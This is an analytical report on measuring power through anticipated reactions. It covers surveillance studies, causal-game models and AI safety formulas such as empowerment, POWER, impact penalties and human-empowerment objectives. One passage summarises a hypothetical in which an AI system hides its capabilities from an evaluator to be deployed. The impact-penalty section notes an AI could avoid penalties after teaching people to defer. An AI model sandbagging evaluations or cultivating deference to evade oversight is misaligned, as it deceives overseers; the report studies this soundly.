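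The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, praises Penney's care but notes an important gap in his data. He had only desktop visits, and readers were moving to their phones, so some of the decline came from the change of device. This is a serious objection to comparing averages, but a weaker one to the sudden drop, because a gradual move to phones should change the slope of the trend without causing an abrupt fall in one particular month.

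News may be a greater problem, because people read about terrorism after an attack, and the Boston Marathon bombing took place in April 2013, two months before the disclosures. If the bombing increased traffic to these articles that spring, the return to normal would look like a drop in June. The effects of the two events are hard to separate with only 32 monthly figures. A comparison with traffic to all Wikipedia articles would not help much, because most have nothing to do with terrorism.

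An earlier study at MIT, described in the Signpost, found that Google searches for sensitive terms fell by 5 per cent after the same disclosures. This supports the direction of Penney's result but suggests a much smaller effect. However, the MIT study measured searches, while Penney measured article views. Someone may still search for a term but decide not to open the article, or may read about the subject on another site.

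Even if fear caused the whole drop, that would not show that the agency had power, in every sense discussed above, over what people read. Nagel's definition would require the agency to have wanted people to avoid encyclopedia articles, and these figures give no evidence that it did. The readers are better described as avoiding a reaction they imagined, from an agency that probably had no interest in most of them.

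### A passive A in the laboratory

In all these cases, either something else was happening at the same time or A sent some kind of message. A laboratory experiment can remove both problems. The researcher decides how much power A has, tells B about it, and makes sure A does nothing.

Many experiments on power were not designed to detect anticipated reactions. Samuel and Zelditch discuss the work of the sociologist Richard Emerson, who held that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. B depends on A more if it values what A controls more, and less if it has more alternative sources. Emerson and his colleague Karen Cook designed their experiments to remove anything that might restrain people from using their power. This makes sense for testing how dependence affects an exchange. But if A uses all its power, researchers can't tell what B would have conceded if A had held that power without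 using it.

Zelditch and Ford later tested the law of anticipated reactions directly by varying A's potential power while A stayed passive. If B complies more when A could impose heavier penalties, even though A has made no requests or threats, the difference must come from what B expects. The same design suits experiments in which A is an AI system.

The law also predicts that when A is more powerful, people who do not know what A wants will make fewer proposals of any kind. They cannot comply with wishes they cannot guess, but they can often stay safe by doing nothing. A nondecision might therefore arise without anyone having suppressed a particular demand. Doing nothing is not always possible, though, as when a professor calls on every student in turn.

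A laboratory test of this kind can establish that potential power is enough to change conduct, but it is a poor guide to how often this happens elsewhere. In an experiment, a researcher tells B plainly about A's power and B has every reason to believe it, whereas in a town like Gary, B has to infer it from gossip and from what happened to other people, and may get it wrong. Participants may also comply because they think the researcher expects it, in which case they are anticipating the researcher's reaction rather than A's.

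### When nobody is free of A

Each of these comparisons needs people who are less exposed to A than others, or who were less exposed at an earlier time. They usually aren't completely free of A, and don't need to be. Officials in Olken's comparison villages still faced a 4 per cent chance of an audit, had to answer to voters, and could in theory go to prison. He therefore measured the effect of making an audit certain, not how much officials would steal if nobody could ever check on them.

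In the numerical model, a comparison of this kind can miss much of A's influence. Suppose that every town in a country has a B that chooses and an A that can overturn the choice at a cost of 2. Every town chooses 5. A researcher then lowers the cost to 1 in a random half of the towns. Those towns move to 4 while the others stay at 5, and the researcher correctly reports that the change moved policy by 1 point. Without A, however, every town would have chosen 9, so the experiment, though sound, does not detect the 4 points that B had already conceded in every town.

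Influence can also spread from one group to the other during a study. Olken worried that officials in neighbouring villages would expect audits too and steal less. The comparison villages would then be partly under the same threat, and the difference between the groups would understate its effect. To prevent this, he assigned whole subdistricts to one group or the other, and he found no sign that the threat had spread between subdistricts. This solution requires a comparison group that the threat does not reach, so it would not work for a threat that everyone in the country has grown up with.

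Havel's greengrocer lived under such a threat. Other shopkeepers put up the same sign, so a researcher comparing shops within Czechoslovakia would have found few without it. Those few would not have made a fair comparison, because shopkeepers who refused when nearly everyone else complied were probably unusually brave. The researcher could instead have used shopkeepers in Austria, who did not fear the regime, but they also differed in almost everything else that affects what a shopkeeper puts in the window.

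A researcher can sometimes wait until A disappears and see whether B's conduct changes. If it does, A had probably been holding B back. If it does not, the result is harder to interpret, because people may not have heard that A is gone or may expect it to return. After several generations, they may also have come to prefer what their grandparents did out of fear. In the model, B would now want 5. Removing A's right to overturn would not change this B's choice, even though B might never have wanted 5 if earlier Bs had not had to choose it.

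## Causal models in which the complying party adapts

The threat of audits reduced theft in Java because officials heard about it before they started building. An ordinary causal model does not distinguish a change that B knows about in advance from the same change made without B's knowledge. Researchers in artificial intelligence have extended these models to include the distinction, which makes it possible to calculate how much of A's effect on policy comes from B's anticipation.

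### Variables, equations and forced values

A structural causal model consists of variables and equations that relate them. *Unintended Consequences* (2026), a paper on updating causal models, divides the variables into exogenous ones, whose values come from outside the model, and endogenous ones, whose values follow from the equations. A graph of the model has an arrow from one variable to another if the second depends on the first. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a constant. For example, pushing a barometer's needle to "storm" is an intervention on the needle and does not change the weather.

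The numerical model, in which B wants 9 and A wants 3, has five variables: B's choice, A's reaction, the final policy, and each side's loss. A either lets B's choice stand or replaces it with 3. Arrows run from B's choice to A's reaction, from both of these to the final policy, and from the final policy and A's reaction to the two losses. B moves first and observes nothing beforehand, so no arrow runs into B's choice, and its equation sets it to 5.

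An investigator obtains the action counterfactual by forcing A to overturn in the model. B's choice remains 5, because an intervention affects only variables downstream of it. Comparing this outcome with the actual one cannot show why B chose 5, because the graph contains B's choice but not the reasoning behind it. If B had wanted 5 all along, the equation for its choice would be the same, and forcing A to overturn would have the same effect on policy.

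### Nodes for goals and rules

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) adds a second layer to the graph. Each variable gets an extra parent, called a mechanism node, which determines how the variable depends on its other causes. The mechanism node for a decision is the party's decision rule. B's rule is "choose 5", and A's is "let anything from 1 to 5 stand and replace anything else with 3". The mechanism node for a party's loss contains the party's goals, including its ideal policy and how much it dislikes a reversal.

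Arrows can also connect these new nodes. An arrow into B's rule means that B would choose by a different rule if the node at the other end changed and all the others stayed the same. In the numerical model, arrows run from A's goals to A's rule and from A's rule to B's rule. No arrow runs directly from A's goals to B's rule, because once B knows what A will overturn, knowing why doesn't help it. A's goals therefore influence B's choice through the two rules, without A having to act.

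Causal models usually assume that changing one mechanism leaves the others alone. The physical relation between altitude and temperature, for example, is the same in a flat country as in a mountainous one. But B's rule changes when A's does. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of dependence to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

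In Kenton and colleagues' simplest example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. Ice makes it slip the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with 90 per cent probability. If that probability fell to 10 per cent and the mouse knew it, the mouse would go left. A thermostat, by contrast, would not adapt if someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room. Its designers would have built it differently had they known, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent.

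An official who follows a rule inherited from his predecessors may, like the thermostat, not adapt, even if the department that wrote the rule would. Another limit of these graphs is that an arrow into B's rule shows only that B adapts to something. The mouse's rule depends on the ice and the cheese, but neither has power over the mouse in any ordinary sense.

The graphs can still help separate fear from trust. To test why an agent responds to a variable, Kenton and colleagues cut off the variable's later effects, with the agent's knowledge, and see whether it still responds. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop caring about the ice. An investigator could likewise arrange for A's reaction to have no effect on policy or on B, and tell B so. B would then choose 9 whatever A wanted if it feared A, but would keep following A's opinion if it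 trusted A's judgement.

Leaving out the mechanism nodes can lead to a wrong conclusion. Kenton and colleagues discuss an earlier proposal to reward a content recommender for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for actual clicks, so that it has no incentive to change the user's opinions. The original diagram seemed to support this. But if the designers built the user model from past clicks, a change in how people respond to recommendations would change the predictions and therefore what the system learned to recommend. The system could then be influencing people in a goal-directed way, and the original diagram would not show it.

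### The anticipatory effect

Hammond and colleagues distinguish interventions made before the parties choose their rules from those made afterwards. In the first case the parties know about the change and can adapt to it, while in the second they keep the rules they already had. The distinction depends on what the parties know when they choose, not on the order in which they move.

The main example is a job market in which half the workers are hard-working and half are lazy, and the firm can see only whether a worker went to university. A job is worth 5 to a worker, and university costs hard-working workers 1 and lazy workers 2. In one equilibrium, everyone goes to university because the firm would reject anyone who had not. Suppose a lottery instead sends a random half of the workers to university. If the firm does not know about the lottery, it rejects the other half, and the workers' average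 payoff is 1.75. If the firm does know, it realises that a degree is no longer informative and hires everyone, which raises the average to 4.25.

The same comparison applies to A and B. Suppose A's ideal moves from 3 to 6, so that A now tolerates anything from 4 to 8. If B keeps its old rule and chooses 5, A lets the choice stand and policy stays at 5. If B knows about the change and can adapt, it chooses 8. The difference of 3 points is the anticipatory effect, the part of A's effect on policy that exists only because B adapts.

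To define it generally, let *P*(*g*, *r*) be the policy that results when A's ideal is *g*, A reacts in the way that is best for it, and B follows rule *r*. Let *r*(*g*) be the rule B would choose if it knew that A's ideal was *g*. If A's ideal changes from *g* to *g*′, then

anticipatory effect = *P*(*g*′, *r*(*g*′)) − *P*(*g*′, *r*(*g*)).

This report introduces the name and the formula, but the formula uses Hammond and colleagues' interventions. Intervening after the parties have chosen their rules would freeze both parties' rules. The formula freezes only B's, so that A can act on its new goal. The table shows why this matters. In every row, A's ideal was originally 3 and policy was 5.

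| A's new ideal | Policy if B keeps choosing 5 | Policy if B adapts | Anticipatory effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, after A overturns | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| 7 | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| 8 | 8, after A overturns | 9 | 1 |
| 9 | 9, after A overturns | 9 | 0 |

When A's ideal moves to 6 or 7, the whole change in policy comes from anticipation, and an investigator who held B's rule fixed would find no effect. When it moves to 9, A would get its way by overturning even if B learned nothing, so anticipation adds nothing to the change in policy and only spares both sides a reversal. The anticipatory effect therefore does not measure all of A's power. Adding it to the change with B's rule held fixed gives the preference counterfactual, which is the full difference that A's goal makes.

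The first row shows that anticipation can also work against A's wishes. When A's ideal falls to 1 and B has not heard, B chooses 5, and A replaces that policy with 1. If B has heard, it chooses 3, the highest policy A will now tolerate, so policy ends up 2 points further from A's ideal.

The formula also works for the capacity counterfactual. The anticipatory effect is then the 4 points that policy moves once B learns that A has lost its right to overturn.

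The formula measures the result of a correct forecast by B, so it must change A's ideal first and then let B adapt. If an investigator instead made B act as though A wanted 6 while A still wanted 3, A would overturn B's choice and policy would fall by 2 points. This belief counterfactual measures the result of B's mistake.

### What counts as a rule

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticises Kenton and colleagues for not defining what makes a variable a mechanism. It points out that one can write the same causal model with or without mechanism nodes, and that their method finds an agent in only one of the two versions.

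The objection applies to the anticipatory effect too. Suppose an investigator treats A's ideal as an ordinary variable that B observes before choosing. B's rule could then be "choose 2 more than A's ideal, but never more than 9". When A's ideal moves from 3 to 6, B follows the same rule and chooses 8. Freezing the rule doesn't change B's choice, so the formula gives an anticipatory effect of zero, although B is anticipating A exactly as before.

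The remedy is to fix B's choice at what B would have chosen under A's old ideal, however the rule is written. B then chooses 5 in the frozen case, and the effect is 3 again. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* avoids the problem in a similar way by stating its definition in ordinary causal models, without mechanism nodes.

### When there are several equilibria

The formula assumes that B has one best rule for each of A's ideals. This is true in the numerical model because B expects A to overturn only when doing so is worth the cost. But if A threatens to overturn everything except 3 and B believes the threat, B would choose 3 and A would never have to carry it out. This is also a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in game theory, because each side's rule is a best response to the other's. Similar threats can support any policy from 1 to 5 when A wants 3, and any policy from 4 to 8 when A wants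 6.

The anticipatory effect then depends on which equilibrium follows the change. If policy begins at 5 and A's ideal moves to 6, the effect could be anything from −1 to 3.

One reply is to require that A's reaction be the best one for A after every choice open to B, including those B never makes. This condition, called subgame perfection, excludes empty threats and restores the answer of 3. Kenton and colleagues adopt it, and also assume that an agent always breaks ties between equally good rules in the same way. But the condition may be too strict for politics, because a parliament might carry out a costly threat once to protect its reputation.

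Hammond and colleagues instead allow a question to have different answers in different equilibria. An investigator can report the full range of answers or check whether a claim holds in every equilibrium. They also consider how much the equilibrium that actually occurred should affect a counterfactual. Their simpler method recalculates every decision rule, while an alternative keeps any rule the change could not have affected. Neither method determines whether officials who have long given way to an empty threat would continue to do so under a parliament with different wishes.

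### Time and information

B can adapt only if it finds out about the change. Kenton and colleagues imagine that the mouse faces the same problem many times. A change to a mechanism lasts through all the trials, so the mouse can learn about it. But a change to an ordinary variable happens in a single trial, after the mouse has finished learning. They concede that measuring a rule exactly would take infinitely many trials.

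Learning by trial also works better when A becomes stricter, because B finds out from a reversal, but B gets no such sign when A becomes more lenient. A researcher who relied on experience alone to inform B might conclude that B adapts only to stricter As. Announcing the change avoids this problem if B believes the announcement.

An investigator should therefore say when they measured the effect. If half of a group of Bs have heard that A's ideal is now 6, their average policy is 6.5, and the anticipatory effect so far is 1.5. The effect will reach 3 only when all of them have heard.

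### A node for B's belief

Hammond and colleagues assume that every party knows the values of the game's parameters. They note that one could relax this assumption, but they do not. Under this assumption, B's rule depends on what A actually wants and can do, so the graph cannot represent power that B only imagines A has.

A simple repair is to add a node for B's belief about A between A's rule and B's rule. Setting this node to a different value gives the belief counterfactual. If B's belief comes from a rumour that has nothing to do with A, no arrow runs from A's rule to the belief, and the anticipatory effect is zero. This agrees with the earlier conclusion that A then has no power over the result.

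*Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) develops a more general solution. Multi-agent influence diagrams (MAIDs) are the game graphs to which Hammond and colleagues add mechanism nodes. In the 2025 paper, each party has its own graph of the situation, which may be wrong, and beliefs about the others' graphs.

In their hypothetical example, a human is checking whether an AI system reports its capabilities honestly, and can see for herself what they are. The system wants her to deploy it. It wrongly believes that she is looking for dangerous capabilities, knows only what it shows her, and will reject it if it seems highly capable. A highly capable system therefore pretends to be weak. She sees the deception and rejects the system, although she would have deployed it if it had been honest. The system, B in this example, has adapted to a reaction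 that the human, A, would not have had, much as in Bachrach and Baratz's misanticipated reactions.

Foxabbott and colleagues also allow parties to reason to different depths. At the shallowest level, a party treats everyone else's rule as a fixed part of the environment. That is enough for A in the numerical model, which only has to judge the choice in front of it. B needs one more level to work out A's rule from A's goals. If B is also unsure whether A has any right to overturn, it is uncertain about the structure of the game itself. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) proposes a "causal Bayesian game" for this kind of uncertainty.

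### Institutions that nobody can rerun

The most serious practical difficulty is that nobody can give a parliament different goals and run the same year again. Kenton and colleagues assume that researchers can measure and set every variable, including the mechanisms. They suggest that their method is most promising where experiments are easy to run, as in software simulations.

An experiment can sometimes change A's means instead of its goals. Olken did this with the audits in Java, where nearly all of the fall in missing spending was probably anticipatory. A similar experiment could separate anticipation from the direct effect of the audits by adding a group of villages that received extra audits without warning. Officials there would keep their old rule, so any difference between these villages and the warned ones would come from anticipation.

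When an experiment is impossible, an investigator can build a model from what is known about the parties and calculate the result. Hammond and colleagues do this for a British regulator's proposal to stop home insurers from charging new and existing customers different prices. They use real figures, such as an average cost of £206 to supply a policy and £38 for a customer to switch insurers. The firms would know about the ban before setting prices, so their pricing rules adapt in the model. The regulator also expected firms to adapt, and predicted that customers who switched would pay more and those who renewed would pay less.

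Such a calculation depends on an assumption about how the parties choose their rules. Hammond and colleagues admit that the assumption they use for insurers is not truly realistic. For New Haven, an assumption of this kind would settle in advance whether Mayor Lee actually adapted to the Citizens Action Commission, which is what Dahl and his critics disagreed about. A model in which Lee always makes the best response to the commission implies that he would adapt whenever its wishes made a difference to him.

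## What formal measures of AI power register

Researchers in AI safety have proposed several formulas for how much power an AI system has, or how much it leaves to people. To see how these formulas treat anticipated reactions, let A be an AI system and B a person who works with it. B might be a manager who sets a spending limit between 0 and 10, and A a system that checks the limit and can replace it. As before, A's preferred limit is 3, replacing the limit lowers each side's payoff by 2, and B chooses 5 but would have chosen 9 without A.

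A formula that misses anticipation may still serve its original purpose, since nobody devised these formulas to detect it. But some researchers use them to judge whether people are losing power to AI systems, and people could lose power through pre-emptive deference, which means adjusting to an AI system's expected output before it has produced any.

### Empowerment

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed empowerment in 2005 as a general measure of an agent's control over what it later observes. The formula is

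empowerment = max *I*(*a*; *s*′),

where *a* is the agent's action and *s*′ is what it observes afterwards. *I* is the mutual information between them, or how many bits an observer learns about the result from knowing the action. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could divide its choices among its actions. If every action has a certain result, empowerment is simply log₂ of the number of different results the agent can produce.

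Suppose A can overturn B's choice without penalty. B then chooses 3, the policy A wants, because A would overturn anything else. Policy is 3 whether A lets the choice stand or overturns it, so A can produce only one result, and its empowerment over policy is log₂ 1, or 0 bits. When overturning carries a penalty of 6, B ignores A and chooses 9. A can then leave policy at 9 or change it to 3, so its empowerment is 1 bit. By this measure, A has more power when B ignores it than when B chooses the policy it wants.

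The zero depends partly on how one describes the situation. If A also observes whether a reversal took place, its two actions have different results even when policy is 3 either way, and it has 1 bit whatever the cost. If A can replace B's choice with any whole number, not just 3, it can produce eleven results and has about 3.46 bits whatever the cost. The figure then describes A's formal right and is the same whether B gives up 6 points or none.

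Looking further ahead doesn't help either. Suppose B first chooses 8, then switches to 5 if A overturns that choice. Over two decisions, A can overturn neither choice, only the first, only the second, or both. These four possible histories give A 2 bits, and A would have the same 2 bits if B learned nothing and chose 8 again.

Empowerment is close to the action counterfactual because it measures how much A can still change, and A can change nothing about a person who has already conceded everything.

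### POWER

Alexander Turner (not the Turner who criticised Friedrich) and colleagues introduced a measure called POWER in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). It averages how well an agent could do over many goals it might have. For a state *s*,

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

*R* is a reward function representing a goal, and E is the average over a chosen distribution of such functions. *V*\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent could collect from *s* onward if it pursued that goal perfectly, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. For a single decision, the measure is A's average result when it makes the best choice for each goal.

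To apply the measure, suppose A's ideal is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 10, and overturning B's choice lets A install its ideal. If B chooses 5, A overturns the choice and loses 2 when its ideal is 0, but lets it stand and loses 1 when its ideal is 4. The average loss over all eleven ideals is 1.64. If A could not overturn anything, the average loss would be 2.73.

So POWER counts A's right to overturn even though A never uses it in the record. An A that wants 3 lets 5 stand, but an A that wanted 10 would overturn it, and POWER averages over both goals. POWER also reflects any penalty for overturning. If there is no penalty, A loses nothing whatever its goal and gets the best possible score, whereas the two-action version of empowerment gave it zero.

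The difficulty is that POWER does not let B respond to A's goal. It uses a Markov decision process, a model in which the next state depends only on the present state and the agent's action. Other people, including B, are part of the environment, which is the same for every goal in the average. B therefore chooses 5 whether A wants 3 or 6, although B would choose 8 if B knew that A wanted 6.

The table compares this calculation with one in which B knows A's ideal and adapts to it. In the second row, A has no right to overturn, but B thinks A does. The figures are A's average loss, so a lower figure means more POWER.

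| | B chooses 5 whatever A wants | B adapts to what A wants |
|---|---|---|
| A can overturn | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| A cannot overturn, but B thinks it can | 2.73 | 1.64 |

The two figures in the first row agree by coincidence. An A that wants 9 does better if B adapts, while an A that wants 5 does worse, because B then knows that A won't overturn 7, and these differences cancel out. (If overturning cost 4, the averages would be 2.55 and 2.82.) More generally, the difference is small because B concedes just enough to keep A from overturning, so B's foresight mainly benefits B.

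The second row shows a more serious problem. If B follows A's supposed wishes, an A without any rights does as well as one that can overturn, but POWER with a fixed B gives the A without rights a worse score. The measure does reflect B's deference in part, since A's average loss is 2.73 and would be 4.18 if B chose 9. But the loss is lower only because 5 is closer than 9 to the average ideal, and it would be just as low if B simply liked 5.

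Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, makes a similar objection to POWER. He points out that a state that gives the agent high reward whatever it does has high POWER, even though the agent controls nothing there. He also reports the criticism that Turner and colleagues' theorems depend heavily on the choice of distribution. The distribution matters here too. If A's ideal could only be 8, 9 or 10 and B chose 9, an A with no rights and no influence would lose only 0.67 on average.

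Adding B's responses to the state lets POWER account for how B responds to what A has done, but not for how B responds to A's goal. After A overturns one choice, the state can record that B is now more cautious, and *V*\* will include whatever A gains from that. The state can also record that B believes A wants 3, but the average over goals then keeps that belief fixed while A's actual goal varies. It measures how well A would do with different goals among people who all think A wants 3. That could be useful for studying deception, but it doesn't measure how far people would adjust to each goal A might have.

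### Penalties with a do-nothing baseline

Other researchers have tried to limit an AI system's side effects by penalising it for changing the world too much. The system receives its ordinary reward minus a multiple of its impact, where impact is the difference between what happens and some baseline. In a common version, the baseline is what would have happened if the system had done nothing.

One such penalty, relative reachability, comes from Victoria Krakovna and colleagues. It averages, over all possible states, how much harder each state has become to reach than it would be under the baseline. Another, attainable utility preservation, comes from Alexander Turner and two colleagues. Apart from a scaling factor, the penalty for an action *a* is

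Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|,

where ∅ means doing nothing and *Q*ᵢ is how well the system could then do at a supplementary goal *i*.

If A does nothing, *a* is ∅ and every term in the sum is zero. In the model, B chooses 5 and A lets it stand. The same happens under the baseline, so the baseline already includes the 4 points that B gave up. If B had ignored A and chosen 9, A would have overturned the choice and moved policy by 6 points, and a penalty proportional to that change would have been large.

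An AI system under such a penalty would therefore do best among people who anticipate its wishes. Whether it could also gain by teaching them to do so depends on when the baseline starts. Suppose again that B wrongly believes A wants 6, chooses 8, is overturned, and then chooses 5. If the baseline is a world in which A has never acted, B would still choose 8 there, so the penalty on the second decision reflects a 3-point change. But some versions restart the baseline at every step and compare A's next action with doing nothing from then on. By that point B has learned from being overturned and chooses 5 whether or not A acts, so A is penalized for the first reversal but not for the deference that follows it.

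A fair reply is that these penalties are meant to discourage harmful actions, and A has not acted. A designer can change what a system does more easily than what people expect of it. If the baseline were instead a world without A, an idle A would be penalized for the 4 points and could reduce the penalty only by acting, such as by telling B that it would tolerate a 7.

### What B can still secure

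It may be more useful to measure B's power than A's. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose that AI systems should aim to preserve and increase the power of the people they deal with. They define an individual's power as

*I* = log₂ Σ *C*(*g*)^ζ,

where the sum is over every goal *g* the person might have. *C*(*g*) is the probability that the person reaches the goal, discounted for delay, when acting as someone with that goal would. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so that reliable success counts for more than a gamble, and they suggest setting it to 2. A person who can choose with certainty among *k* goals has log₂ *k* bits.

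In the model, let B's possible goals be the eleven whole-number policies from 0 to 10, and ignore the discount. Without A, B can secure any of them and has log₂ 11, or 3.46, bits of power. If A can overturn B's choice, B can secure only the policies from 1 to 5, because A would replace anything else with 3, and B's power falls to log₂ 5, or 2.32, bits. The measure therefore shows that A has reduced B's power by more than a bit without doing anything.

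If A has no right to overturn B's choice but B believes that A does, B still chooses 5, even though all eleven policies are open to B. An imagined threat therefore doesn't change a measure of B's options.

However, *C* in Heitzig and Potham's formula depends on a model of what the person would do, so the formula does not measure options alone. Suppose this model includes B's false belief, and that when B wants a policy outside the range B believes in, B settles for the nearest one within it. B then reaches only the goals from 1 to 5. The table gives B's power by both methods.

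| | Policies open to B | Bits, counting options | Bits, counting goals B would reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| No A, and B knows it | 0 to 10 | 3.46 | 3.46 |
| A can overturn, and B knows it | 1 to 5 | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| A cannot overturn, but B thinks it can | 0 to 10 | 3.46 | 2.32 |
| A can overturn, but B thinks it cannot | 1 to 5 | 2.32 | 2.32 |

Counting options does not detect the imagined threat, but counting the goals B would reach does. The second method gives the same figure for an imagined threat as for a real one, so an investigator who measured 2.32 bits for B could not tell from this number whether to restrict A or correct B's mistake.

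Neither method shows what A wants. If A's ideal moves from 3 to 6, B can secure the policies from 4 to 8. That is still five policies, so B still has 2.32 bits. But if B wants 9, A is now much less of an obstacle, because B can choose 8 instead of 5. Heitzig and Potham deliberately made the formula treat all of B's possible goals alike, because they do not want AI systems to rely on guesses about what people want.

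The formula also leaves open how B learns about A. In the 2026 paper, people adapt to what the system has visibly done, not to its policy, which they can't observe. If A's developers changed its ideal from 3 to 6 without telling anyone, B's modelled conduct would stay the same. This is a reasonable assumption about people who lack information, but when a system has no track record, the modeller has to supply the beliefs people use to anticipate what it will do.

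In an earlier version of the measure, presented in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) assume that people expect the worst action the system has not explicitly ruled out. In their main example, a robot can do one of two tasks, and a person has two buttons to press. If the robot commits to a particular task for each button, a fully rational person has 1 bit of power. If the robot plans to respond to the buttons but does not say how, the person can only guess. With ζ at 2, the person's power then falls to −1 bit, which is worse than the 0 bits left by a robot that does one task without asking.

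The same assumption has a large effect on B's power. If A has not committed itself to tolerating anything, B expects A to overturn every choice. Only a B who wants policy 3 then sees a reason to prefer one policy over another, and a B with any other goal chooses at random. B's power is about 0.05 bits, compared with 2.32 if A commits itself to tolerating policies 1 to 5. Even if A would never use its right to overturn B's choice, B has only about 0.11 bits until A says so.

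Here a reaction that never comes reduces B's power almost to nothing, so the measure does register anticipation. But we can infer little about real people from the result. Heitzig and Potham explain that they chose the assumption to give the robot a reason to make commitments, not for its realism, and it applies equally to a B who trusts A completely. It also covers only actions A could actually take. If A has no right to overturn, B knows this in the model, so an imagined threat has no effect unless the modeller includes it in B's habits.

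The 2026 paper reaches a similar result with less extreme beliefs. A perfectly rational person gives some probability to every action the system has not ruled out, so a system that maximises human power does best to commit in advance to the policy it would have followed anyway. A system that maximised people's empowerment in Klyubin and colleagues' sense would have no such reason to commit, because that measure does not include people's beliefs about what the system will do.

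### An adviser whose messages change nothing

In all these cases A can do something to B, or B thinks it can. Many AI systems only give advice, which a person can always ignore. Oberman argues that this makes them safe in a single exchange but not in a long relationship, in which people may come to check the advice less and less. His example is a driver who starts by asking an assistant for directions. A year later she follows its route turn by turn and could no longer work out the way herself.

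The central quantity in his model is ε, the fraction of a person's conduct that follows the advice. With probability ε the person does what the message directs, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Reliance changes from one round to the next according to

ε′ = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε),

where δ is the rate at which it fades and η is how strongly the latest message encourages it. A flattering or engaging message has a high η, even if it recommends exactly what the person was going to do.

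Oberman requires any measure of the adviser's power to be exactly zero when its messages are causally inert, that is, when they make no difference to what happens. He then defines this power as the greatest change the adviser could bring about through its messages, compared with a world that has no adviser:

Dev = sup TV(*f*ᵐ, *f*⁰).

*f*⁰ describes how often the person would be in each situation and take each action without the adviser, giving less weight to later rounds. *f*ᵐ describes the same when the adviser follows a plan *m* for its messages. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between any event's probabilities under *f*⁰ and *f*ᵐ. The formula takes the highest value (sup) over all plans.

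Now suppose B writes a document that A will comment on. B trusts A's judgement and expects A to recommend 3, so B writes 5 instead of 9. A then recommends 3, and B changes nothing. A's message had no effect, because B would have written 5 whatever A recommended. By Oberman's condition, A has no power here, but B would have written something else if B had expected different advice.

Oberman compares the person's conduct with what it would be without an adviser, which in this case is 9, so the comparison could in principle include the full 4 points. But in his model the adviser can affect the person only through messages, and B chooses 9 on any round when B does not follow one. The model therefore cannot represent a B who writes 5 before any message arrives. An investigator who took B's usual conduct as the baseline, without checking what B did before the adviser existed, would record 5 as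 B's own choice and find no effect of the adviser.

Oberman acknowledges that he also leaves out people who use the content of a message to form a different plan, such as a driver who infers traffic ahead from a recommended turn and takes a third route. Pre-emptive deference goes one step further, because the person forms the plan from what they expect the message to be. The condition about inert messages makes sense because Oberman wants to find out whether restricting a system to talking makes it safe, and for that purpose it is natural to assign zero power to a system nobody listens to.

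Under this condition, though, the model can show the driver regaining independence when her driving hasn't changed. Suppose she eventually learns which routes the assistant prefers and stops switching it on, but keeps driving those routes. There are no more messages, so η is zero and reliance fades. If δ is 5 per cent a round, ε falls by half in about 14 rounds.

Oberman's measure of the person's power, the value they can guarantee whatever the adviser says, comes closer to the idea of unused power. In his smallest example, a person repeatedly chooses between a hard task worth 1 and an easy one worth 0. If the adviser always recommends what the person would have chosen anyway, the person gets the full value of 1 every round. But the guarantee is only 1 − ε, or 0.2 when ε is 0.8, because the adviser could start recommending the easy task. Oberman connects this with the republican idea of freedom,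 which holds that a person is unfree if someone else could interfere with them at will, even if nobody does.

One can apply the same accounting to an A that overturns choices, although Oberman does not. If A overturned everything, B would lose 8 whatever B chose. The actual A tolerates 5, so B loses 4. Oberman's index of disempowerment starts with the worst-case loss and subtracts a credit for how much better the adviser actually behaves. Here that gives 8 − 4 = 4, the amount B gives up in the capacity counterfactual.

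The result is correct because the index assumes that the person makes the best response to the adviser's actual conduct. This assumption also means that the index misses an imagined threat. If A cannot overturn anything, B's best response is 9 and the index is zero, even if B chooses 5 because of an imagined threat.

Oberman regards his measure of the adviser's power as Dahl's definition in mathematical form, since both compare what B does with what B would otherwise do. But there are no messages in Dahl's general definition, so it covers a B who writes 5 because of what A is expected to recommend, while Oberman's measure is zero in that case.

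### Adding the missing comparison

Empowerment needs a preference counterfactual, and the simplest way to add one is to replace A's action in the formula with A's ideal and let B know that ideal before choosing. The formula then measures how many bits A's ideal can convey to policy. The table compares this version with the original, in which A can only let a choice stand or replace it with 3.

| Cost to A of overturning | Points B gives up to an A that wants 3 | Bits from A's actions to policy | Bits from A's ideal to policy |
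|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 3.46 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 3.17 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2.58 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 |

The new version puts the five As in the right order. B concedes nothing to the A in the last row, but the new version gives that A 2 bits because B would still concede something to an A that wanted 0, 1 or 2.

This improvement requires more assumptions. Someone has to list the goals A might have had and say how B would respond to each. The number of bits depends on the list, much as POWER depends on its distribution. For an AI system, a different goal might mean a differently trained system, which B would need time to get to know. If B's responses are derived from game theory instead of observed, there may be several equilibria and so several answers. The new version also gives the same score to an adviser whom B trusts and a supervisor whom B fears, so it measures influence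 in a broad sense.

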